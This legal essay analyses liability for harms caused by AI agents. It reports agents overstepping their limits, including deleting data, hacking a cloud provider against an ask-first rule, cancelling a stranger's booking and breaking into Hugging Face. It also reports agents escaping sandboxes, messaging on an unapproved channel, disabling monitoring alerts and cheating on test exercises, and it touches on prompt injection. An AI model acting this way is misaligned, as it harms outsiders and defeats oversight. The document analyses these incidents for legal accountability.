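*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. Published incidents show agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions, so a company that deploys one ought to know that such harm can happen. It can't then defend itself by saying that a particular act was strange, because the way the harm came about doesn't matter. The authors are promoting a registration system for agents, which gives them a reason to describe the danger as obvious, but their argument rests on ordinary negligence cases. Some members of the Singapore group reasoned the same way.

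"Something unexpected" is too broad to count as a type of harm. If it did count, everything an agent could do would be foreseeable, and the foreseeability requirement would exclude nothing. The Singapore group thought foreseeability would remain a problem unless claimants could point to a defined type of harm. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, adds that a general expectation of misbehaviour may show that some duty existed, but doesn't help a court divide fault among several parties.

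These objections defeat the most general form of the argument. But the published incidents are more specific, and a claimant can group them by the harm involved. Two of the incidents below come from Yao. The one involving the hard drive comes from *AI agents behaving badly*, a warning to ordinary businesses from ICAEW, an accountants' body.

| Became public | Incident | Type of harm |
|---|---|---|
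| July 2025 | Replit's agent deleted a live database | Loss of business data |
| December 2025 | Google's Antigravity reportedly wiped a hard drive while sorting a designer's files | Loss of personal files |
| February 2026 | A coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Damage to reputation |
| March 2026 | An agent asked to arrange a speaking slot at Davos agreed to a $31,000 sponsorship | Unwanted financial commitment |
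| August 2026 | AISI reported that Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project | Attacks on strangers' systems |

Courts judge foreseeability by what the defendant should have known at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed in 1947 because an anaesthetic had become contaminated through invisible cracks in its glass containers. Lord Denning warned against looking at the accident "with 1954 spectacles", and the hospital was not liable because nobody knew of that danger when the operations took place.

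A firm that connected a coding agent to its live database in early 2025 could make the same argument, but a firm that did so in late 2026 could not. By September 2026, Australia's prime minister was telling reporters that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a public health website, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). Having issued a credential early doesn't protect a firm indefinitely, because it can revoke the credential whenever it learns of a new danger.

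As agents take on more general work, they may cause a type of harm unlike that in any earlier incident. Under negligence law, the victim would bear that loss, and only some form of strict liability would shift it to someone else.

### When a later act breaks the chain

A defendant may admit that it granted access carelessly but argue that a later act by someone or something else caused the harm. American courts call a later act that relieves the defendant of liability a superseding cause. A later act does not relieve the defendant if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

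In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in an English house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief stole jewellery. The decorator was liable because the reason to lock a door is to keep thieves out. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* contains a similar rule, which applies even if the later act is a crime. In *Lamb v Camden* (1981), by contrast, a council's contractors broke a water main and made a house unsafe to live in, and squatters moved in and damaged it. The council was not liable for the squatters' damage because the reason to take care around a water main is to prevent floods and subsidence.

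An AI agent's own choice will seldom break the chain of causation. Courts give special weight to people's free and deliberate acts, and an agent isn't a person. More importantly, firms restrict permissions because agents may misuse them, so the misuse is the risk that made the broad grant careless. But the grant doesn't cause the harm if the agent never uses it. If the agent had stopped the pump through an unknown flaw that required no credential, the administrator credential would not have caused the flood.

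Yao proposes that an agent's choice should relieve the user of liability in some cases. An employer is not vicariously liable when an employee abandons the job for their own purposes, which lawyers call a frolic. Yao describes an agent that replaces its assigned goal as on a "computational frolic", and would make its developer strictly liable for a defective design. The proposal addresses vicarious liability, which users probably don't have anyway, since software is not an employee. It would not give a connecting firm a defence to a claim that the firm was careless in granting access.

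A user's careless prompt rarely breaks the chain of causation, because firms know that tired people write vague instructions. Deliberate misuse is more likely to do so. If a shift supervisor ordered the agent to flood a factory out of spite, the company could reasonably argue that the sabotage was a superseding cause. That argument weakens if dozens of people could give the agent orders and the company had never checked which orders it would carry out.

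Outsiders can also give an agent instructions by hiding them in a web page, email or file that it reads, a technique called prompt injection. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies, describes agents complying with people who were not their owners. A hijacked agent may also delegate its authority to another agent. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes an account of a compromise in which the coding agent Cline passed its user's authority to a second agent that the user had never evaluated or configured.

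If a firm gives an agent powerful permissions and lets it read text from strangers, the risk of a hijacking should have made the firm cautious. The hijacker is also liable, but is usually harder to find. The firm has a better defence if the agent read only the firm's own alarms and an attacker got in through a flaw nobody knew about.

### The Singapore hypothetical

The Singapore group tested these rules on its invented case of Alice, who uses Company Y's personal assistant, an agent that can operate a computer. Her personal details are in a document stored with cloud provider Z, and her credit card has a payment limit. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask before doing anything sensitive or high-impact, including making purchases and opening sensitive data she hasn't authorised it to open.

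Alice tells the agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. She is asleep at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document, and it hacks into Z's servers to get the data. The hack causes more downtime, which costs Z money. It also makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers then lose money to identity thieves.

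The software recorded the agent's reasoning before the hack. The agent described the hack as a high-impact action that would normally require asking Alice, then noted that she was asleep and that the class might fill up.

The group considered what each actor controlled and what care might have required of it.

| Actor | Possible reasonable measures | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions; build safeguards against illegal or harmful acts; disclose known weaknesses | Safeguards still have limits |
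| Supplier of the browser tool | Provide a tool that works; perhaps block sites known to be harmful | The tool did exactly what the model selected |
| Company Y | Test whether the agent disobeys or breaks the law; provide approval features; disclose remaining risks | Y's warning said little more than that agents can act unexpectedly |
| Alice | Tell the agent to ask first; watch it work | Constant watching would be a heavy burden for a lay user |
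| Provider Z | Take standard security measures; perhaps use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep software out | Z may not have known that agents used its service |
| Customers whose data leaked | Choose where to store documents | They controlled nothing else |

The group concluded that the break-in could have happened even if every actor had taken reasonable care. In that case the victims would have no claim in negligence, even if they could establish that companies like Y owe strangers a duty of care, which is uncertain.

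The hypothetical shows that least privilege has limits. The access Alice gave the agent, one document and a capped credit card, was hardly excessive, but the agent then obtained access that nobody had granted. A claim based on the access she granted would fail.

The claim against Y looks stronger than the group's conclusion suggests. It is unclear from the facts whether Y had built a feature that stops the agent when a user fails to answer. The agent's written reasoning points directly to that safeguard, and Y was best placed to provide it. Y could reply that a hack consists of many small steps, each of which might look like routine browsing, so an approval feature might not have caught it. The victims would need an expert to show that the feature would have caught the hack.

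Foreseeability was a further obstacle, because the group thought it arguable that hacking was an abnormal and disproportionate escalation for an assistant that handles daily activities. That view was reasonable when the paper came out in May 2026, but it has become much harder to defend since AISI and several AI companies disclosed that their agents had attacked outside systems. The identity thieves' actions would probably not break the chain of causation, because misuse by criminals is a main reason to keep personal data private.

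### The Australian fitness class

The gym booking that the Australian Signals Directorate drew attention to was a real case much like Alice's. The Australian broadcaster ABC had reported it in August 2026, and The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* gives the fullest technical account. *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class* (Tidy, 2026) identifies the user as Andrew Bird of Melbourne. Bird had grown tired of booking a popular class, and in April he gave the job to an agent that ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenClaw, software for directing agents through chat apps.

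Besides booking classes months ahead, the agent moved Bird from fourth to third on a waiting list by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place. The gym's software checked customers' identities before they made a reservation or joined a waiting list, but not before they cancelled, so the agent could remove a stranger but could not put them back. Bird had the agent write to the software company about the flaw.

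The accounts disagree about whether Bird asked to move up the list before the agent made the cancellation. Tidy reports that he did, while The Next Web reports that the agent had already made it, unprompted, while testing what it could do. The order matters legally. If Bird asked first, he knew that the agent had just bypassed one of the gym's rules, so he had reason to expect it to bypass another. The security researcher Florian Roth also noted that the gym offered no legitimate way to jump the queue. If the agent acted first, Bird looks much more like Alice, who was asleep and had asked for nothing improper.

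Bird appears to have taken fewer precautions than she did, since no report mentions him telling the agent to ask first. But he was awake to read the agent's messages, and he tried to undo the damage. The gym's software company was in a weaker position than Z, which had taken standard security measures. If the company sued him, Bird would argue that its own carelessness should reduce its damages. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* quotes a security executive who traced the incident to the user's goal, the agent's autonomy and the company's broken authorisation.

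A lawsuit is unlikely, because losing a place on a waiting list barely counts as damage. Hayden Delaney, an Australian technology lawyer, told the ABC that liability would depend on what the user authorised, what risks people could reasonably anticipate and whether the conduct was in trade or commerce. He called this an unknown area of Australian law. The facts are also uncertain, because Bird works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers sceptical, and he has deleted his blog post about the incident.

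### What logs have to show

A timestamped record would establish the order of events in Bird's case. Yao treats such a record as the main evidence in any claim about an agent. It should contain the user's inputs, the agent's outputs and tool calls, its intermediate reasoning and every change in the system's state. A claimant needs different parts of the record to prove different faults.

| Alleged fault | Useful records | What would support the claim against the water company or its suppliers |
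|---|---|---|
| Access | Permissions on each credential, and the credential behind each command | A restricted credential would have made the pump controls reject the command |
| Task | The exact instruction, its limits and any later changes | The supervisor wrote "clear the alarms" and set no limits |
| Monitoring | Alerts and approval requests, with the times at which people opened them | An alert went unread for forty minutes before the flood |
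| Model | The model's version, its standing instructions and the full text it received before the command | The model had a clear ban on touching pumps and breaks it again in repeated tests |

The agent's log may record that the agent sent a stop command, but only the pump controller's records can prove that the pump stopped. A claimant should ask for both, along with the records of the system that issued the credential.

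These records also help a court decide whether each fault caused the damage. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1968), a casualty doctor in London carelessly refused to see a man who had drunk poisoned tea. The claim failed because the man would have died even with treatment. Similarly, a missing alert made no difference if the log shows that the damage became irreversible nine seconds after the agent's command, too soon for anyone to act on an alert. But if restricting the agent's credential would have prevented the flood, and so would requiring a person to approve its commands at night, both omissions caused the flood and neither excuses the other.

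Yao suggests putting these questions to the log about the specific step that did the harm:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and its permissions?
- Was it high-risk, for example because it was irreversible or affected outsiders, and did the agent take it without confirmation?

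In the water company's case, the answer to all of these questions would be yes. Yao would therefore treat stopping the pump as an unauthorised means to an authorised end and focus on whoever failed to require confirmation. If nothing connected the goal to the harmful step, Yao would treat the agent as having replaced its goal and focus on the developer. The questions are useful because judges can answer them without understanding how the model works, but the resulting division of liability is only a proposal.

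A fault in the model is the hardest to prove. The Singapore group pointed out that nobody can say exactly how many training examples a model needs, how varied they should be or whether people labelled them all correctly. Some members thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to identify what had gone wrong. A claimant who sues over access or monitoring doesn't need to identify a fault in the model.

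### How far to trust an agent's written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, which is called chain-of-thought. This seems to help Alice, because if the agent knew her rule and set it aside, better wording would probably not have prevented the loss, so her wording probably did not cause it.

A model generates its written reasoning in the same way as its other output. IMDA warns that this reasoning isn't a direct trace of how the model reached its decision and may leave steps out. Anthropic's researchers tested this in 2025 by adding hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

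Omissions are therefore weak evidence. The risk of flooding may have influenced the model's output even if its reasoning never mentions the factory. A positive statement is more useful, especially if the model wrote it before acting and the log shows matching tool calls. An explanation that the agent gives afterwards, as PocketOS's did, deserves less weight because the model may have composed a plausible story to answer the question.

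The best check is to run the same situation many times with one detail changed. If the agent hacks Z just as often with a stricter instruction, that supports Alice far better than any sentence in its reasoning. The test requires the same model version and inputs, which perhaps only the vendor or model developer has.

### Lost and withheld records

The companies most likely to be liable usually control the logs, which Yao acknowledges is a conflict of interest. Yao proposes that courts treat missing or selectively designed logs as evidence of a defective design. Courts could also infer that the records would have hurt the party that controlled them, or require that party to disprove the claim.

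Current American law is less favourable to claimants. In federal courts, a company must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it anticipates a lawsuit. If it carelessly loses them, the judge can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side's case. The judge can tell the jury to assume the lost records were unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. California's standard jury instruction also applies only if a party intentionally concealed or destroyed evidence.

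These rules apply only to records that once existed. A vendor whose agent never logged its tool calls has destroyed nothing, so the factory owner would have to argue that a careful vendor would have kept a log. Even if that argument succeeded, the missing log did not cause the flood. Either Yao's proposal or a statute requiring logging would close this gap.

A claimant should quickly ask for the records to be preserved, since routine deletion may remove them within weeks. After the Hugging Face incident, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents, according to Axios. The factory owner's lawyers should send similar written requests to the water company, the vendor and the model developer, because a company that receives one can hardly deny that it anticipated a lawsuit.

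### Presumptions that help claimants

Sometimes a claimant can prove carelessness without knowing exactly what went wrong. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from an English warehouse onto a man in the street. The court let him proceed without proof of how it had fallen, since barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless someone is careless. California has turned this rule into a presumption that the defendant must answer with evidence.

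The law professor Anat Lior applies similar reasoning to AI, telling Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the car's data. The inference is weaker for agents. If an agent can break into a cloud provider even when everyone took care, as the Singapore group thought possible, the break-in doesn't show that anyone was careless. The inference is stronger when the circumstances point to a human decision, such as giving an alarm-clearing agent a credential for every pump.

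The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives claimants more help. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the defendant doesn't. The court must also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions. A worker hurt in the flood could use them against the agent's vendor, but the factory's owner could not.

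Singapore's group discussed presumptions, record-keeping duties and simpler forums for consumer disputes, but recommended more study before adopting any of them. Some members thought courts could manage the problems of proof as they had with earlier technologies. Others thought AI was unlike those technologies because the companies know so much more than the people they harm.

### Harm that passes through several agents

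The problem gets worse when one agent delegates work to others. Srinivasan, on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal blog, describes systems in which a coordinating agent divides a request into parts and picks specialist agents from other companies to carry them out. There may be no person who chose that combination, and the firm connecting the agents may not know which ones took part.

Suppose the water company's agent passes a recurring alarm to a diagnostic agent with the message "resolve the alarm on pump 4". The diagnostic agent traces the alarm to vibration and asks a third agent to remove the vibration, which it does by stopping the pump. Each message is a reasonable response to the one before, but the third agent's instructions didn't mention the alarm. Without a record of every message, the factory owner can prove only that the third agent stopped the pump, even though that may have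 been the least careless of the three steps.

Existing rules are a poor fit for harm involving several developers' agents, as Srinivasan explains. Product liability has rules for companies that assemble a product from other companies' components, but they are designed for cases where someone chose the components in advance. Section 1714.46 stops each developer from blaming its agent's autonomy, but doesn't set out how to divide responsibility among them. A court that wants to treat the companies as jointly responsible still needs evidence of what each contributed.

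California has a rule for one version of this problem. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit his eye. He couldn't prove whose gun it came from, so the court required each hunter to prove that the pellet wasn't his. The rule applied because both hunters had been careless, so it wouldn't help the factory owner if only one of the companies was at fault and nobody could tell which.

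Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log at every handoff that records which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. The logs would also need a common identity standard that links each agent to its developer, because they are of little use if nobody can tell whose agent they describe. Some of the technology exists. For example, the OpenTelemetry project has published common formats for recording agents' actions and tool calls.

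Srinivasan also suggests a rebuttable presumption that the coordinating agent's developer bears primary responsibility. Victims would then know whom to sue, and the developer would have a reason to keep the good records it would need to rebut the presumption. But the presumption could fall on the wrong company. If the water company let its agent bring in outside agents and pass its administrator credential to them, the company made the more dangerous decision, and it could monitor the pumps better than any developer could. A presumption against the firm that connected the agents would suit that case better, provided the firm could recover from a developer whose agent had garbled the instruction.

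## The lawsuits over OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most accidents with agents involve several companies, each of which can blame the others, but OpenAI filled nearly every role in this one. It built the model, gave the agents their access, set the task and was responsible for monitoring them. Two lawsuits in California, neither filed by Hugging Face, now seek to hold OpenAI responsible.

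### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each exercise, an agent has to exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the filters that stop its public models from hacking.

The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet. They could install software through an internal package service, which had internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and got online through it. Agents that were stuck on their exercises then looked for the answers elsewhere, including at Hugging Face. They got into its live systems by using credentials leaked online and exploiting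 more previously unknown flaws. By 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, they had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Published figures for the size of the attack differ, partly because they measure different things. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. METR, a research nonprofit that investigated the incident, found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days. It also found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI never approved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

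Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's staff began investigating after an internal alert on 19 July and linked the agents to the attack the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports instead that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The two accounts may be compatible, because OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials before it linked its agents to the attack. In both accounts, the attack was over before anyone at OpenAI knew about it.

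### One company in every role

A claimant could criticise OpenAI's choices about access, the task and monitoring without having to work out which company made them.

OpenAI gave many of its research agents the same credential for the package service. Its best defence is that nobody knew about the flaws that let agents use the service to get online. That defence is reasonable for the first escape, in May, but poor for July, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of the service and still let them use a rebuilt version that could reach the internet.

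The task made cheating more likely. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on their message channel during the attack. AISI warned of the same danger after its own test. OpenAI could fairly say that a test of maximum ability needs very hard exercises, but it could have used the same ones and trained its agents to stop when they got stuck, which it now says it is doing.

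OpenAI also had software that checks agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, which it ran on much of its other work but not on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is close to an admission that better monitoring would have prevented the harm, but OpenAI improved the software with hindsight from the incident. A claimant would have to show that the version available in early July would also have caught the agents.

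### Earlier incidents as notice

To prove negligence, a claimant would have to show that OpenAI should have recognised the danger before the attack. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own technical report.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents got online through the package service and used it to leave each other messages | An internal team noticed some of this |
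| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Investigators found that someone had taken administrator control of the service | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known flaws |
| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resumed | Relied on the new restrictions |
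| 8 July | Agents got online again through a different flaw | Didn't detect the escape until after 19 July |

California courts let claimants show notice using earlier incidents that differ somewhat from the accident. In *Laird v. T.W. Mather* (1958), a case about a fall in a department store, the state's Supreme Court required only that the earlier incident should have drawn the defendant's attention to the danger. A company that sees agents leave their sandbox during a hacking exercise has good reason to worry that they will attack other people's computers, even if, as OpenAI could argue, the early escapes mainly disrupted its own systems.

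OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of responding to the July outage didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages. That probably wouldn't help much in a negligence case, because American law generally treats what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge, even if they never tell their managers. A claimant would also quote OpenAI's blog post, which says that some early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, rather than its technical report, which says they "could" have.

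The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that OpenAI gave his office. This is weaker evidence of notice than it sounds, because an incident can only have warned OpenAI if it happened before the Hugging Face attack and someone at OpenAI knew, or should have known, about it. For example, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that an attack on the software library RubyGems took place in May but came to light after July. Incidents after July are more useful as evidence that the problem will recur, which matters because both suits seek injunctions.

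### The nonprofit's suit: computer crime

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Its main claim is that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, which prohibits "knowingly and without permission" accessing a computer or causing it to be accessed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant" into Hugging Face's systems.

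Only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can sue directly under section 502. LASST therefore relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant challenge business practices that are unfair or that break another law. LASST has to prove that:

- it lost money or property because of the practice
- OpenAI broke section 502, or acted unfairly even if it didn't
- the conduct is likely to continue or happen again, since LASST wants an injunction and isn't asking for damages.

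LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the incident. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that diverted staff time can count as lost money or property if an organisation was responding to a threat to its mission and not preparing a lawsuit. LASST has a real chance of meeting that test, but OpenAI can argue that telling regulators about dangerous technology is part of such a group's normal work.

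LASST's bigger problem is proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the group makes two arguments. The first is that the agents themselves acted knowingly. METR found that some agents' written reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", but an agent isn't a legal person, so a court would have to treat model-generated text as the company's own knowledge. The second argument cites section 1714.46, which rules out the autonomy defence but doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing.

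LASST also alleges that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that willful blindness means believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. Neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough. The employees who let the test continue on 27 June knew that agents were misusing OpenAI's own network, but nothing published shows that they thought the agents would probably break into another company. OpenAI also investigated the July outage and tried to fix its cause instead of avoiding the facts.

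Evidence in a letter that a group of state attorneys general sent to OpenAI in August could change that. *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a report that earlier tests "yielded cases in which monitoring systems had been disconnected", but the quotation doesn't make clear who disconnected them. If employees did it to avoid seeing what the agents were doing, LASST's argument would be much stronger. If the agents did it, the incident was a serious warning but not willful blindness.

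LASST can also fall back on its claim that OpenAI's practices were unfair, which doesn't depend on section 502. It argues that OpenAI left others to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. California courts haven't settled on one definition of unfairness in cases like this, so the outcome is hard to predict.

Another difficulty is the wording of the injunction LASST wants, which would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, either directly or through its agents. If a court decided that OpenAI hadn't known about the July attack, the same attack could happen again without violating the injunction. An injunction that required monitoring of every cybersecurity test would be easier to enforce and more likely to prevent a repeat. LASST has also asked for an order against unfair business practices, which might allow a court to require such monitoring.

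OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident serious and says it has taken a series of actions in response, but describes the lawsuit as "completely without merit".

### The Attorney General's suit: public nuisance and unfair competition

California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a separate suit in the same court on 16 November. Like LASST's suit, it names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. Bonta alleges that OpenAI developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about its safety. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

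As a public prosecutor, Bonta can bring an unfair competition claim without showing that the state lost money, while LASST has to prove injury. To show deception, he needs to prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead a reasonable person, but not that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it had strong safeguards while removing them in its own tests. OpenAI could reply that its assurances were about the products it sells, and that it openly tests models with reduced safeguards. The exact wording of each statement will matter.

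His other claim is that OpenAI is a public nuisance. Under California's Civil Code, a nuisance includes anything that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. It is public if it affects a considerable number of people at once. Bonta must also show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and that OpenAI's conduct helped cause it. Courts weigh the harm against the social value of the conduct, so OpenAI can point out that it runs these tests to learn what safeguards its models need.

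Nuisance law traditionally dealt with problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers, and whether it extends to this case is the weakest part of the claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. That decision helps Bonta because it applied nuisance law to a business's conduct across many properties. But the lead paint was already in those homes, whereas much of the danger from OpenAI's tests comes from attacks that may never happen. Courts elsewhere have been more cautious. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its opioid marketing, partly because it thought the claim stretched nuisance law too far.

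Bonta would do better to rely on what OpenAI's agents have already done. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations about agents entering their systems, and that the state says some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. These incidents affected many more people than the attack on Hugging Face alone. But a court might see them as separate intrusions rather than one condition affecting the public.

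*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure came too late to show what OpenAI knew in July, but it supports an injunction because it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring still had gaps months later.

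The money at stake depends on how the court counts violations. Bonta wants a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The claim over misleading statements could lead to far larger penalties. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson after the trial judge had counted misleading communications about its pelvic mesh products individually.

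Bonta also wants disgorgement, an order to give up profits from the unlawful conduct. A private claimant generally can't get this under the Unfair Competition Law, but a recent California statute allows the Attorney General to seek it. The amount would be hard to calculate because the model that drove most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. Bonta would have to connect the risky tests to profits from other models, or show that misleading safety claims brought in customers.

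OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. The comparison with other labs is a form of the common-practice argument that Judge Hand rejected in *The T.J. Hooper*. It may even help Bonta, because OpenAI can hardly call the danger unforeseeable if every lab knew that agents might behave this way.

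### Can later safeguards prove earlier carelessness?

Since the attack, OpenAI has tightened the isolation of its tests and begun monitoring the reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. In November it described a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A claimant would naturally ask why OpenAI didn't have these safeguards in July.

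Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars claimants from proving negligence or other culpable conduct with evidence of precautions the defendant took after an accident. Federal courts have a similar rule. Without such rules, a company might delay an obvious repair for fear that a jury would treat it as an admission of fault. Delay would be especially harmful here because the same agents could attack someone else in the meantime.

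A court can still admit evidence of later precautions for another purpose, such as showing that the defendant controlled the thing that caused the harm. In *Alcaraz v. Vece* (1997), a tenant stepped into a broken water meter box on a strip of lawn that the city owned. The landlord later built a fence around the lawn, and the California Supreme Court held that the fence could help show that he controlled it. OpenAI is unlikely to dispute control. But if it argued that nobody could have halted the agents quickly, a claimant could probably use the halt system to show that a quick halt was feasible, though perhaps not that it was feasible in July.

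Whether section 1151 excludes evidence of a precaution also depends on when the precaution was taken. OpenAI removed its shared credential from new research workloads on 5 and 6 July, after the package service failed but before agents broke into Hugging Face, so section 1151 wouldn't exclude evidence of the removal in a claim over the break-in. Similarly, if OpenAI's agents attack another company in 2027, the halt system will predate that attack, and a claimant can ask why it didn't stop them.

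Section 1151 doesn't clearly apply to every claim in these suits. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court allowed evidence of a later design change in a strict product liability case because the claimant didn't have to prove negligence or culpable conduct. Bonta could make the same argument about his deception claim, which doesn't require intent, and perhaps about nuisance. OpenAI would reply that in his complaint he accuses it of reckless testing, which sounds like culpable conduct.

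OpenAI may want to discuss its new safeguards anyway. Its best argument against an injunction is that it has already fixed the problem, and its public replies to both suits mention the steps it has taken. If OpenAI relies on those safeguards, the plaintiffs can question how well they work. A court could consider that evidence when deciding whether to issue an injunction, but still refuse to treat it as proof that OpenAI was careless in July.

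The rule also doesn't keep OpenAI's investigation findings out of evidence. The decision to let a test continue on 27 June and the lack of reasoning monitors on these tests both predate the attack. A company can generally repair its systems without giving a claimant evidence of negligence, but publishing a detailed account of its mistakes is riskier. OpenAI published such an account, and both lawsuits draw on it.

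### Other claims, and why Hugging Face matters

Other plaintiffs are testing broader legal theories. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) announced that a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and a SpaceX company on 12 November to stop them developing AI systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. The nonprofits accuse the companies of knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). A claim about a whole industry's future products will be harder to connect to a particular injury than a claim about a specific attack.

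Alabama also opened an investigation in August into whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), from the Alabama Attorney General's Office. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users, and the Florida Department of Legal Affairs called the company's conduct a public nuisance in that case. A Florida ruling wouldn't bind a California court, but it would be an early sign of how judges view nuisance claims against AI companies.

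Hugging Face would be a more natural plaintiff than any of these, because the agents broke into its systems. As the owner, it could sue under section 502 and recover the reasonable cost of checking whether the agents had altered or damaged anything, but it would still have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. A negligence claim would avoid that requirement, but in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a gas leak recover purely financial losses. Hugging Face would therefore want to show damage to its servers or data, beyond the cost of investigating and changing its credentials.

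LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group went ahead because Hugging Face wasn't taking action, which he attributed to unspecified "structural reasons". The two companies have cooperated. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was giving Hugging Face's security team access to its restricted cybersecurity programme, and quoted Hugging Face's chief executive thanking OpenAI for its collaboration. This doesn't prevent Hugging Face from suing later. Section 502 generally allows three years to sue, so the company has until at least July 2029.

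## Dividing the loss: shares, contracts and insurance

Suppose the factory owner has proved that everyone it sued was careless. The jury sets the water company's own fault at 60%, the shift supervisor's at 10% and the vendor's at 30%. The agent isn't a legal person, so it gets no percentage. The $10 million may still be split differently from these percentages, because a defendant may owe more than its share, a contract may move part of the loss to someone else, and an insurer may refuse to cover it.

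### Several and joint liability

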